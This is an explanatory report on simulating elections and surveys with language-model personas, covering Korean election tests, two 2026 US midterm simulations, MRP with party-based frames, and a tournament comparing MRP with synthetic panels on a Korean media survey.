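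The correlation between simulated and exit-poll results across groups was 0.92 for Qwen3 and 0.93 for EXAONE. These figures overstate the simulations' accuracy because each group contributes a data point for each of three candidates, one of whom, Sim Sang-jeong, won only 2.4% of the national vote. A simulation that split every group evenly between the two main candidates would also correlate strongly with the exit poll, because it would get Sim's low share nearly right. The average error per group was 7.8 points for Qwen3 and 6.4 for EXAONE.

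The narrow gender gap could have come from the ideology labels or from the votes. Kang assigned ideology from two decades of survey answers, so the label of a 25-year-old man in 2022 depends partly on what young men thought in 2003. If this makes the labels of young men and women too similar, adding sex and age to the ideological targets, with recent survey data, would help. But young men and women are also divided over feminism and military service, which a three-way scale from progressive to conservative captures badly. A moderate young man and a moderate young woman may vote very differently, and reweighting moderates as a group would not reproduce that difference.

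The comparison was harder still in 2025 because the two-way ballot left out Lee Jun-seok. He came first among men in their twenties, with 37.2%, but won only 10.3% among women of that age, according to Asia Economy's *Exit Polls Show Lee Jaemyung's Landslide*.

Exit polls are also an imperfect benchmark. The 2025 one overstated Lee Jae-myung's national share by about 2.3 points, but an error of that size can't explain why a 25-point gap shrank to 6 or 7.

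### Turnout weights

A census-matched electorate includes everyone old enough to vote, even people who stay at home. Nearly all the agents voted, whereas *The 2024 South Korean National Assembly Election* (Spinelli, 2024) reports a turnout of 67%. Real voters are older on average than the adult population, and older Koreans are more conservative. The error is therefore in the composition of the simulated electorate, and weighting is the right way to correct it.

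Kang weighted each agent by the official turnout rate for the agent's age band. The table shows the change in mean absolute error, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

| Model | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Llama | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| EXAONE | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Kang reports six improvements in eight runs, but the reported figures contain only five. No predicted winner changed. The effects are small because turnout differs only moderately between age bands, so the weights are mild and can't change an estimate much.

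The three runs that got worse are the three that had wrongly predicted a conservative victory. Turnout weights give older agents more influence, which should move any estimate towards the conservatives. That reduces the error if a model has overstated the progressive vote, but increases it if the conservative vote was already too high. The weights were equally correct in all eight runs, but in these three the surplus of young agents had been offsetting part of the model's response error.

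Weights by age alone also miss differences within an age band. In the 2022 presidential election, estimated turnout among people in their twenties was 68.4% for women and 62.6% for men, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea’s latest elections shows age, regional divides*. Because the two groups voted so differently, ignoring this turnout gap would overstate Yoon's support in the age band by about half a point. The effect on the national result would be much smaller.

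### Weights fitted to past results

Kang's last correction also uses weights, but it gets them from election results. The adapter, as Kang calls it, gives agent i the weight

wᵢ ∝ exp(β[model, ideology] + β[ideology, province])

The first β depends on the agent's ideology and on which language model cast the vote. The second depends on ideology and province. Exponentials keep every weight positive, and the program scales the weights to add up to the number of agents. With four models, three ideologies and 17 provinces, the program must estimate 12 + 51 = 63 values of β. It picks the values that bring the weighted vote shares closest to the official results of past elections, with a penalty for large values. Kang calculates that the penalty makes the adapter about as flexible as a model with seven free parameters.

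All moderates in a province who vote through the same model get the same weight, so the adapter can offset an error in their votes only by changing the numbers of conservatives, moderates and progressives.

If the 2025 electorate were reweighted to give Lee 53% while keeping moderates at 48% of voters, Qwen3's would need only 18% progressives and 34% conservatives, because its moderates favoured Lee too much. EXAONE's would need 38% progressives and 14% conservatives. The real electorate had a single ideological makeup, so these weights can't both describe it. They compensate for errors in the model's responses by changing the makeup of the electorate. They may also undo part of the census match, because the formula doesn't hold each province, age group or sex to its true share.

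The weights can still be useful for forecasting, because if a model makes the same error at every election, an equal and opposite distortion will correct it. Kang tested this by fitting the adapter to four elections and applying it to a fifth, for each of the five elections in turn. The baseline is a simple average of the four models, and the errors are in percentage points.

| Election left out | Simple average | With the adapter |
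|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| 2020 parliamentary | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2022 presidential | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 parliamentary | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 2025 presidential | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Average | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Correct winners | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The adapter improved predictions for three elections and made them much worse for one. Average error fell by 0.3 points, but one fewer winner was predicted correctly. The gain is slightly overstated because Kang chose the penalty strength that gave the lowest average error in this same test.

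A permutation test casts more doubt on the adapter. Kang took the 2020 election, where the adapter had helped most, and refitted it 100 times, each time shuffling the results among the training elections. If the adapter had learned how the models err, it should have done much better with the real results than with shuffled ones. Its error with the real results was at the 56th percentile of the errors with shuffled results, so about half of the shuffled versions did at least as well. The test is coarse, because four elections can be shuffled in only 24 ways, but it gives no sign that the adapter had learned anything specific to the elections it trained on.

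Kang kept the local elections of June 2022 out of the fitting to use them as a separate test. The adapter reduced the average error in the parties' national vote shares from 2.29 points to 1.57. With or without it, the combined models picked the winning party in 12 of 17 provinces but the wrong party nationally. The conservative People Power Party had won by 54% to 44%. If the models reversed that lead in votes, their errors for the two main parties must have averaged at least 5 points, and only a large number of tiny parties could bring the average across all parties down to 1.57. EXAONE by itself had an error of 0.54 points and was right in 15 provinces, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be the best of the four models.

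Kang names the 2026 local elections as a further test. They took place in June, after the paper appeared. The Democratic Party won most of the major races but narrowly failed to take Seoul, according to Taipei Times' *South Korea’s Democratic Party fails to flip Seoul* (2026). Four years earlier, the People Power Party had won 12 of the 17 provincial contests. The adapter's weights depend on model, ideology and province, not the year, so it would apply the same correction to both elections. To get both right, the votes that the language models generate for the agents would have to reflect the swing between them.

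## Two simulations of the 2026 US midterm elections

Most of the Korean elections took place before the language models finished training, so the results may have been in the training data. Simulating an election before the vote rules this out. Two teams did so for the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026. One team's simulation gave the Democrats a lead in the House vote that was 10 points larger than their lead in the polls. The other team's simulation underestimated the Democrats' margins in Senate races by almost 6 points on average.

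Both studies measure the margin, which is the Democratic share of the vote minus the Republican share. If 1% of voters switch from one party to the other, the margin changes by 2 points, so an error in the margin is about twice as large as the corresponding error in a party's vote share.

### Personas with memories and news

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House elections. They drew on Cognitive Aspects of Survey Methodology, a line of research that breaks answering a survey question into steps such as understanding the question, recalling relevant facts and forming a judgement. Each persona had an invented biography and memories of important events, and some also received news. The language model then determined in stages whether the persona would vote, and for whom. The researchers used MRP to turn the answers into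 national and district estimates.

Jonaitis and colleagues also ran a baseline of personas with only demographic traits. Adding the biographies, memories and news moved the estimate towards the Democrats, which they describe as the correct direction. This implies the baseline was less Democratic than the polls. But the richer personas overshot, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. That is 10 points from the polls, so the richer personas were closer than the baseline only if the baseline had the Republicans ahead by more than 1.3 points.

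The Democratic lead was also much smaller in a late survey of human voters. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) interviewed 3,915 likely voters between October 27 and 30, and 53% chose the Democratic candidate for the House while 44% chose the Republican.

Polls of the Senate races discussed below were 3.8 points too Republican on average. If the House polls had the same lean, the true Democratic lead was about 12.5 points, and the simulation still overstated it by 6 points.

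MRP gave each demographic group its proper share of the population, but the estimate still depended on the model's predictions of whether each persona would vote and for which party. The turnout predictions alone can create a lead. If half the personas support each party, but the model predicts that 70% of the Democrats and 60% of the Republicans will vote, the Democrats win by 7.7 points. If real turnout was equal, this lead is a composition error, because the simulated electorate contains too many Democrats. Census weights can't remove the error, because the census doesn't record which party's supporters will vote.

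Jonaitis and colleagues randomly assigned some personas to form their judgements from news and others, called retrievers, to see no news. Because the assignment was random, the groups' makeup differed only by chance, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from the way the model produces them. The personas with news gave the Democrats a larger lead, though the uncertainty was substantial. The study didn't test all the other additions separately.

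Current news also made most answers worse in THESEUS, the simulation from the survey firm Verasight that did well on presidential approval, when Morris and colleagues added it to the prompts. The personas treated the news summary and the national opinion they inferred from it as instructions, and became more alike. Real Democrats and Republicans can draw opposite conclusions from the same story. If simulated partisans don't, news that is bad for the president's party may move personas of every kind against it.

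### Reading what people wrote

Two members of the House team had earlier used a language model to analyze data from real people instead of simulating respondents. For *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) collected posts from Twitter users who mentioned Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 presidential election. They used GPT-3.5 to infer each user's likely vote and traits such as age, income and education from the user's profile and recent posts. This produced a table like a survey's, ready for MRP.

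In this method the model classifies opinions that people have already expressed, so others can check its work. Cerina and Duch had 2,492 paid workers label users from the same sample. The model and the workers agreed on 81% of the roughly 3,500 users in the table for the 2020 vote. When both expected a user to vote for one of the two main parties, they agreed on the party 97% of the time. Most disagreements were about who would vote. When the workers expected a user not to vote, the model agreed only 20% of the time.

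The model did worse on some of the traits that define cells. Cerina and Duch calculate that in a sample of 1,000 people, using the model in place of a human rater would move about 590 people into the highest income bracket, above $100,000, and 183 into the college-educated group. These people's real opinions would then be assigned to the wrong cells and weighted incorrectly.

People who post about a candidate also differ politically from people who don't, even within a demographic cell. Cerina and Duch therefore added a bias-correction term to the MRP model. If Biden supporters are twice as likely as Trump supporters to be in the sample in every cell, an evenly split cell will appear to favour Biden by 67% to 33%. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to each cell's logit, so subtracting 0.69 restores the true figures. Ordinary cell weights can't make this correction, and it requires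 outside information about the size of the imbalance.

With this term, the method estimated the 2020 state results about as accurately as FiveThirtyEight's averages of conventional polls. But OpenAI released GPT-3.5 after that election. *PoSSUM* (2025) describes a related system that ran during the 2024 presidential campaign, partly to test whether the approach works on events outside the model's training data.

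*PoSSUM* also states that any replacement for a poll should let researchers learn something new about public opinion. Posts from the week before an election can show that some of a candidate's supporters have lost patience. A persona can be given news of what the candidate did that week, but the model still has to guess how people reacted.

### Fourteen Senate races

The second simulation started with much more political information about each persona. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe a test on 14 competitive races. They built a frame with 21 million cells, calibrated it to the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 party identification figures, and drew 1,000 personas per state from it.

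OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated the probability that each persona would support each candidate. Recording probabilities avoids a fault described earlier, in which a model turns a 60% chance into a certain vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with that day's polling averages. The table gives the error in each forecast's margin between the two parties, in percentage points.

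| Measure | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error left after removing the average lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two. The squared root-mean-square error equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so the remaining error for the synthetic respondents is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0. The simulation's larger lean accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the simulation and the polls. The rest comes from the simulation's less accurate estimates of the differences between states.

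Chance can't explain the lean. Randomly drawing 1,000 personas adds an error of at most about 3 points to a state's margin, and the average error over 14 independent draws is less than 1 point. But getting one more winner right in 14 races is no evidence that the polls were better.

The polls' 3.8-point lean in 2026 was about the size of a typical miss. Morris (2026), in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, compared polling averages 18 days before each election since 2000 with the results, and estimated a typical miss across the country at 3.7 points. Some of the 2026 lean may also be a real shift towards the Democrats in the last five weeks, which would have affected the simulation's score by the same amount.

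Verasight scored both sets of forecasts against the preliminary returns that the *New York Times* reported by November 5, two days after the election. Later counts could change the errors and perhaps a winner, but not the finding that the simulation was on average 1.9 points more Republican than the polls, because that figure compares the forecasts only with each other. If late ballots favoured the Democrats, for example, the Republican lean of both sets of forecasts would grow by the same amount.

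Freezing the forecasts left Verasight little room to adjust them after seeing the results. But Verasight, which sells human survey data, also designed the simulation, and a company that sells synthetic respondents might have built a better one.

### What party and past vote can fix

The best argument for poststratifying personas is that cells can include politics as well as demographics. If a persona is described as a Republican woman who voted for Trump in 2024, the model can predict her vote fairly easily, and the frame supplies the number of such women. With demographics alone, the model also has to infer each persona's party, and a wrong inference causes response error that weighting can't correct. Adjusting for party and past vote also made the Xbox poll accurate.

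Human data gives an idea of how much such a frame can achieve. *Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion* (Morris, 2026) describes MOSAIC, an MRP model that applies real survey answers to cells that include both party and past vote. Official counts don't record how individuals voted, so Morris estimated this from surveys linked to voter records, then adjusted the estimates to match each state's official result.

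Election results provide little information about the politics of people who didn't vote, so for party identification Morris used about 26,000 interviews from surveys that recruit people by postal address and include non-voters. Party data matter because demographic weighting leaves a political skew. In the Cooperative Election Study, a Democratic lean of about 2.4 points remained after Morris matched the sample to the population on both demographics and geography.

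In a test on the 2024 presidential election, Morris calibrated the frame to the 2020 result. The model's root-mean-square error for a state's vote share was 1.6 points, and it predicted the correct winner in all 50 states. Once the cells included party and past vote, adding detailed geographic information changed the error by only 0.01 points. A person's neighbourhood is useful mainly for predicting how they vote, and party and past vote predict that better.

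How a survey records party also matters. Many Americans call themselves independents but say they lean towards a party. When Morris counted these people as partisans, the error for Alaska fell from 7.5 points to 1.6.

In competitive Senate races, the model's errors were 2.1 points of vote share in 2022 and 2.0 in 2024, or roughly 4 points in the margin. That is about half the error of Verasight's synthetic respondents. The comparison is loose because the elections differed and the human interviews took place closer to polling day. Morris also chose some features of MOSAIC by comparing their accuracy on these same elections, so the results look somewhat better than those of a true forecast would.

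Even so, its margins of error were far too narrow. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the state presidential results contained 36%, because the calculation treated the frame as exact. A simulation with the same kind of frame has this problem too, and its generated answers add errors that a standard MRP interval ignores. Jonaitis and colleagues list calibrating uncertainty among the unsolved problems with their own method.

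### Where the political anchors run out

Verasight compared its synthetic respondents with the CNN Voter Poll, group by group. The simulation usually got the direction of a difference right, such as which of two groups was more Democratic, but understated its size. Its largest errors were for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024.

Of the two political variables in the frame, party provides little information about independents without a lean, and past vote provides little about 2024 non-voters. When a persona has neither a party nor a past vote, the model faces the same problem as with a purely demographic persona. The errors were larger where the political information was weaker, which gives some support to the argument for political cells. That argument is limited, however, because a close election can depend on these voters.

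Suppose 40% of voters are committed Democrats, 40% are committed Republicans and 20% have no attachment to either party. The table gives the percentage of each group that supports the Democratic candidate.

| Group | Share of voters | True support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed Democrats | 40% | 96% | 93% |
| Committed Republicans | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Neither | 20% | 60% | 50% |
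| All voters | 100% | 52% | 50% |

The errors for the two parties cancel out, but the error for the remaining fifth of voters turns a 4-point Democratic win into a tie. The frame is exactly right, so poststratifying on party would leave the estimate at 50%.

The correlation between the simulated and surveyed groups was 0.79, but correlation doesn't measure compressed differences between groups or an overall lean. If real support for the Democrats in three groups is 30%, 50% and 70%, and a simulation gives 35%, 45% and 55%, the correlation is 1, even though the largest gap has shrunk from 40 points to 20 and the average is 5 points too low. Compression also reduces how much reweighting the groups can change the overall estimate.

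Errors also persisted within the parties. THESEUS took demographic profiles from the census and used about 15,000 human interviews to assign each persona a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote. Morris and colleagues then weighted the personas so that each party, and each combination of race and party, made up the right share of the total. Even so, the personas within each party split too evenly, with Republicans not conservative enough and Democrats not liberal enough.

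Morris and colleagues estimate that, of THESEUS's average error of 6.6 points across 16 questions, 3.6 points came from assigning political traits and 3.0 from the language model. This split is approximate because errors from the two sources can cancel out, in which case their sizes don't add up to the total error. But it suggests that better political data would improve such a simulation and leave a sizeable error.

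Copies of real respondents avoid the assignment problem because researchers know each person's politics. For *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), Verasight gave the model the party and ideology of 1,500 survey respondents. Some versions added official records of whether each person had voted, and the fullest also added their opinion of Trump's tariffs.

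The most accurate version for the congressional vote came within 1 point of the human survey, but it was the least accurate for Trump's approval rating. On immigration, the version with the most information was off by 11.3 points. Morris and colleagues report that the added opinions helped the model predict more individuals correctly but did not correct the totals. This can happen if the remaining mistakes mostly favour the same side. Tuning the prompt to match an election result could therefore make it less accurate on other questions.

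### A frame from the last election

A frame matched to the 2024 vote describes 2024 voters, and the midterm electorate was different. In *Turnout or persuasion?*, Bronner (2026) studied 13 of the 2026 Senate races, in which the Democratic margin was 6 to 26 points better than in the 2024 presidential election. He attributes about 70% of the gain to changes in who voted and about a fifth to people switching sides. Ballots are secret, so these are estimates from a statistical model. In Georgia, Texas and South Carolina, switching accounted for about a third of the gain or more.

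Turnout can change an election result even if no voter switches parties. Suppose Trump won a state in 2024 by 52% to 48%. In 2026, 80% of the Harris voters and 70% of the Trump voters return, all vote for the same party again, and nobody else votes. The Democrat wins by 2.7 points, a swing of 6.7 points. A simulation that kept the 2024 electorate would forecast a Republican win by 4 points, even if the model predicted every persona's vote correctly.

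This would be composition error, and it could explain part of the Republican lean in Verasight's forecasts. The right weights would remove the error, but to choose them a researcher would have to know five weeks ahead which party's supporters would stay home.

A better turnout model may not help if the simulated votes are wrong. Morris tested two sets of turnout weights in MOSAIC, one based mainly on whether people voted in 2020 and one based on whether they said they intended to vote. The second set made the estimates less accurate in four of five elections. New turnout weights don't change the response error within cells, so if the model is least accurate for the most reliable voters, giving them more weight increases the bias. The Korean turnout weights had the same effect in three of their eight runs.

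The only improvement was in the 2022 House elections, where the error in district vote shares fell from 4.2 points to 3.9. Weights based on a presidential election overrepresent people who skip midterms, so there was more error in the electorate's composition to remove.

Polls weighted on recalled vote had a different problem, because some Trump voters no longer said they had voted for him. Nuttycombe and Foley find that these people are mainly younger, non-white or infrequent voters who are unhappy with his performance. Verasight's frame avoids this error by matching the official 2024 result. But the model still has to predict how a young person who voted for Trump in 2024 would vote in 2026. If it treats such people as loyal Republicans, including their past vote in the description will push the forecast towards the Republicans.

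Another simulation of the 2026 Senate elections relied on past results even more heavily. A later version of *Matching-LLM* (2024) used the profiles of 31,341 people from the Cooperative Election Study in 33 states. With the DeepSeek model, the simulated votes alone gave the Republicans a 51–49 majority. The main forecast gave the simulated vote shares a weight of 18% and the 2020 results a weight of 82%.

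This mixture limits the effect of the language model's mistakes, since a 10-point error in a simulated vote share moves the forecast by only 1.8 points. It also mutes real changes that the model captures, so if a party's support rises by 10 points and the simulation reflects all of it, the forecast rises by only 1.8 points.

### Errors in opposite directions

The House simulation was 10 points more Democratic than the polling average, while the Senate simulation was 1.9 points more Republican. The Senate simulation's 5.7-point error is relative to the actual results, which were more Democratic than the polls.

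The results may differ because the 2024 votes in Verasight's frame tied its personas to a good Republican year, while the House personas drifted left as invented details accumulated. Simulations of earlier American elections had shown that kind of drift. But the studies also differed in the offices they simulated, the prompts they used and whether personas saw news. Neither study ran the other's personas, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results came from the frames.

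Errors in the party identification figures probably don't explain the Republican lean on their own. While checking MOSAIC's test on the 2022 elections, Morris found that the frame mistakenly used party figures from 2024, when the public was about 3 points more Republican. Correcting this moved the Senate estimates by about 0.6 points of vote share, or 1.1 points in the margin. At that rate, the party shares would have to be wrong by about 15 points to produce a 5.7-point lean. Errors in turnout or in the model's predicted votes are more plausible sources.

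Ratto found that different language models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Errors in the differences between groups also vary across studies. Smith found that models exaggerated these differences in Pew's tests, whereas Verasight found that they understated them in the Senate races.

A fixed adjustment for "AI bias" would therefore be risky. Subtracting the House simulation's 10-point excess from every simulated Democratic margin would have made the Senate forecasts almost 16 points too Republican.

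## A tournament between MRP and synthetic respondents

A researcher who has some human answers can measure a language model's error instead of borrowing an adjustment from another study. But the same answers could be used in MRP without personas, so synthetic respondents are worth adding only if they improve on the estimates a small human sample produces without them. Kim tested this by running ten estimation methods on the same small samples from a Korean survey.

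The survey covered media habits, not votes, so the study can't show how large a political error would be. It does show how different ways of combining human and synthetic answers behave, and some of its results follow from algebra that also applies to votes.

### The survey and the personas

The Korea Media Panel Survey covers the members of about 4,000 households every year. Kim took 8,675 people from the 2024 survey and sorted them into fourteen cells (two sexes by seven age bands). The main results are for six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person uses YouTube, a messaging app or a paid subscription.

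Kim treated the full survey's weighted average in each cell as the truth, then drew 200 small random samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people). Each method estimated all fourteen cells from each sample. In some tests one cell had no respondents, and in others the methods had to estimate the 2025 results from 2024 answers. The errors below are mean absolute errors across cells and questions, in percentage points.

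The MRP model is the small one from the first section, with a sex difference and partially pooled age effects. It needs no final weighting because the target is the individual cells rather than a national total. The study therefore tests only the accuracy of estimates within cells, which poststratification doesn't change.

Kim registered the methods and the rule for declaring a winner before running the comparison. One method beat another only if it had the smaller error in at least 97.5% of the draws. Kim had already studied the same data and run a pilot with samples of 100, so the predictions were not blind.

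The synthetic answers came from that earlier work, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*. Kim and Cho (2026) gave about 8,000 personas from NVIDIA's census-matched Korean collection to two language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE. The set of answers is called a synthetic panel, and a Gemini panel cost about $25.

Across eight questions, the average error in a cell was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Giving every cell the survey's overall average would have produced an error of 11.6. Gemini exaggerated the link between youth and technology, and underestimated streaming video use among people in their sixties by 64 points. EXAONE's errors varied less with age and more from question to question.

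Wording had a large effect too. The survey describes short videos as an "OTT" service, a term that Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho replaced it with names such as YouTube Shorts and TikTok, the share of Gemini personas who watched short videos rose from 32% to 77%. The personas were the same in both versions, so demographic weights could not have corrected the difference.

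### When every cell has respondents

With 100 people spread over fourteen cells, a typical cell has about seven respondents. Averaging the answers in each cell gave an error of 10.9 points, compared with 6.5 for MRP. Kim fitted a curve to the errors of the plain averages and calculated that plain averaging would need about 384 people to match MRP with 100. The registered prediction was that plain averaging would catch up with MRP when both had between 200 and 400 people, but at 800 MRP still had the smaller error, 3.0 points compared with 4.7.

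Raking to sex, age and education changed the error of the plain averages by at most 0.05 points. The problem in these small samples was noise within cells, which raking doesn't reduce.

The synthetic panel helped most when there were very few human respondents. With 50 respondents, correcting EXAONE's answers gave an error of 8.7 points, about the same as MRP's 8.8. With 800, the corrected panel's error was 6.8 points, more than twice MRP's. By Kim's curve, a plain average of about 350 respondents would have been as accurate as that corrected panel, so a researcher with 800 would have got a more accurate estimate without the personas.

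Reusing the 2023 survey of 9,699 respondents unchanged gave an error of 3.7 points, lower than MRP with 400 people. When Kim cut the survey to the same size as the new sample, it was less accurate than MRP at every size.

### When a cell has no respondents

Synthetic respondents look most useful for groups that a survey didn't reach. To test this, Kim removed each of the fourteen cells in turn and estimated it from people in the other thirteen. The table gives the errors for the removed cells, including the errors from three ways of using the panel that the following paragraphs explain.

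| Method | 50 people | 200 people | 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average of the human sample | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| EXAONE panel as a fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| EXAONE panel with its error subtracted | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemini panel with its error subtracted | 10.1 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| MRP with the EXAONE panel as a covariate | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| MRP with the Gemini panel as a covariate | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

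### The panel as a fixed prior

A prior is a starting estimate that a statistical model updates as data come in. Suppose the panel puts use of a service in some cell at p₀, and y of the cell's n human respondents use it. In the beta-binomial model, a standard choice for yes-or-no answers, the updated estimate is

estimate = (y + κp₀) / (n + κ)

The prior counts as κ extra respondents, a fraction p₀ of whom use the service. If p₀ is 60%, κ is 20, and three of ten real respondents use the service, the estimate is (3 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 50%.

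If the cell has no respondents, y and n are both zero, and the estimate is κp₀/κ. Answers from other cells can change κ, but it cancels out, leaving p₀. The estimate therefore equals the panel's figure, including its error. With EXAONE, the error was 14.42 points when the human sample had 50 people and 14.43 when it had 800. With Gemini, it was 13.65 with both sample sizes.

The same would happen with votes. If the personas of young men in one province are 15 points too progressive, interviewing thousands of people elsewhere won't reduce that error.

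The problem also occurs without synthetic data. When Kim used the 2023 survey as the prior for a missing cell, the error was 3.67 points at every sample size, the same as with no new respondents. The error was small only because the 2023 survey was accurate.

This qualifies the suggestion in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) that combining model-generated priors with smaller human samples is perhaps the most promising near-term use of simulated respondents. When the prior is fixed separately for each cell, a cell's estimate can improve only if that cell has human respondents. Even in those cells, the estimates were less accurate than MRP's at every sample size. MRP also uses priors, but it pools information across cells, so respondents in one cell help it estimate others.

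The fixed prior had one advantage over MRP, a smaller maximum error in small samples. Its largest error in a removed cell was about 42 points, compared with about 50 for MRP. Because the fixed prior ignores the human sample, an unlucky draw can't distort it. But its accuracy depends on the panel, and a panel that was 60 points off somewhere would have had a larger maximum error than MRP.

### Subtracting the panel's error

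Another option is to measure the panel's error in the cells that have respondents and assume the missing cell follows the same pattern. Kim subtracted the human rate from the synthetic rate in each observed cell, fitted a straight line to these differences by age, and subtracted the line's value for the missing cell from that cell's synthetic rate.

For example, suppose personas understate streaming video use by 10 points among people in their thirties, 20 points among those in their forties and 40 points among those in their sixties. A straight line fitted to those gaps gives a gap of 30 points for people in their fifties. If the synthetic rate for women in their fifties is 45%, the corrected estimate is 75%.

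With 50 people, this reduced EXAONE's error in the missing cells to 9.52 points, compared with 11.09 for MRP. The corrected panel was better in 92.5% of the draws, short of the 97.5% the rule required. Neither method clearly won at 100 or 200 people, and MRP won at 400 and 800.

Kim later built a stronger version of MRP, in which neighbouring age bands resemble each other and the difference between the sexes can vary with age. With 50 people, its error was 9.86 points, so these ordinary improvements to the human-only model removed most of the corrected panel's lead.

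The registered comparisons for missing cells tested two synthetic methods, the fixed prior and the corrected panel, against two methods that used only human answers, MRP and a beta-binomial model. Each synthetic method was run with two language models and five sample sizes, which gave 40 comparisons. The synthetic methods won 10, the human-only methods won 22 and 8 were undecided. All 10 synthetic wins were over the beta-binomial model, which did not use age or sex and estimated missing cells less accurately than the sample's overall average did.

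Subtracting an error also adds noise, because a small sample measures the error imprecisely. When Kim applied the same correction to the 2023 survey, the error for missing cells rose from 3.67 to 5.60 points with 100 people, and fell to 3.27 only with 800. The correction is worthwhile if the source's error is larger than the noise in measuring it, as it was for the synthetic panel at every sample size.

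The corrected panel stopped improving at around 8 points partly because its errors did not follow a straight line. Kim and Cho had tried more flexible corrections with about 2,600 human respondents in all fourteen cells. Straight-line corrections left errors of 8.3 points for Gemini and 6.7 for EXAONE. Using the data to select from several shapes, usually a curve, lowered the errors to 4.9 and 4.4. Kim's tournament therefore probably understates what a well-chosen correction can do. But plain averages of the same 2,600 people's answers had an error of only 3.6 points.

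A correction can also go out of date. In 2024, Gemini's personas overstated the use of generative AI by 26 points. Real use then rose from 13.7% to 31.6% within a year, and a new set of answers for 2025 was only 5 points too high. Subtracting the 2024 error from those answers would have made them about 21 points too low.

In *Improving Small-Area Estimates of Public Opinion by Calibrating to Known Population Quantities*, Marble and Clinton propose calibrating policy estimates to election results. This method also depends on errors carrying over, in this case from estimates of the vote to estimates on other questions.

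### The panel as a covariate

MRP already uses facts about each state, such as its last election result, to predict opinion there. A synthetic panel can enter the model in the same way, as one more predictor, or covariate. Kim added a single term to the regression:

logit(π) = α + β·female + u(age) + γ·(s − s̄)

Here s is the logit of the panel's rate in the cell and s̄ is the average of s over all cells. The model estimates γ and its other parameters from the human answers. If the panel's differences between cells are unrelated to the real ones, γ should be near zero, which leaves ordinary MRP. If the panel's differences are twice the real ones on the logit scale, γ should be about 0.5.

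The panel's overall level doesn't affect the estimates, because adding the same amount to every s also adds it to s̄. In the first section's example, the personas leaned toward a candidate, giving 55% and 75% support in two groups where true support was 40% and 60%. On the logit scale, one synthetic figure is 0.45 below their average and the other is 0.45 above it. With α at 0, γ at 0.9 and no other terms, the model returns the true 40% and 60%.

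Both α and γ have to come from human answers, so with only two groups the personas would add nothing. With many groups, the same two numbers apply to every group, including any the survey missed, so they can't correct an error specific to a missed group.

With 50 people, the Gemini version had an error of 8.33 points in the missing cells, compared with 11.09 for the registered MRP. Its error was lower at every sample size, although the gap shrank to 0.9 points with 800 people. With 50 people, its error was also 1.5 points lower than the stronger MRP's. When every cell had respondents, its advantage over the registered MRP was 1.7 points with 50 people and 0.2 with 800.

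The EXAONE version was less useful. It improved on the registered MRP by 0.8 points with 50 people, but the stronger MRP did at least as well without any synthetic answers.

These covariate results are exploratory because Kim built the combined model after the tournament, when the weaknesses of the other methods were known, and tested it on the same survey. The test was also fairly easy because only one cell was missing at a time. The sample could still include men in their fifties when it had no women of that age. If a survey missed a whole age band, the model would have to rely much more heavily on the panel.

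Gemini made the better covariate, even though EXAONE had made the better corrected panel. A correction has to get the level of each cell right, whereas a covariate only has to capture useful differences between cells. The age effects in MRP can absorb much of Gemini's exaggeration of age differences.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, found something similar in a different field. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, using older models' recorded answers to improve the estimates. Two older models were about equally good at predicting which questions the new model would get right, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. But using one as a covariate reduced the typical error from 8.2 points to 7.8, while using the other reduced it to 7.2. A panel's accuracy therefore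 doesn't determine how much it will improve MRP, and researchers have to test that with human answers.

### Intervals that were too narrow

None of the methods that reported margins of error gave reliable ones. Across all eight questions, when every cell had respondents, MRP's 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with a sample of 50 people and 82% with 800. When the model used 2024 answers to estimate 2025, coverage fell from 69% to 52% as the sample grew. More respondents made the intervals narrower but did not remove the bias caused by the model's assumptions or by using year-old answers.

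Some of the shortfall may have arisen because Kim's MRP model used unweighted counts, while the target was a weighted average. The two differed by about 2 points in a typical cell.

Adding the panel as a covariate didn't solve the problem. Its intervals contained the truth 80% to 89% of the time when every cell had respondents. The fixed Gemini prior did much worse in missing cells, where its intervals contained the truth 53% to 56% of the time. A forecaster who used either method for a close election would be too confident about who was ahead.

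### The missing teenagers

The survey's two youngest cells cover ages 10 to 19. The persona collection starts at 19, which NVIDIA gives as the age of majority in South Korea, so all the personas in those cells are 19, compared with only 15.5% of the survey respondents in them.

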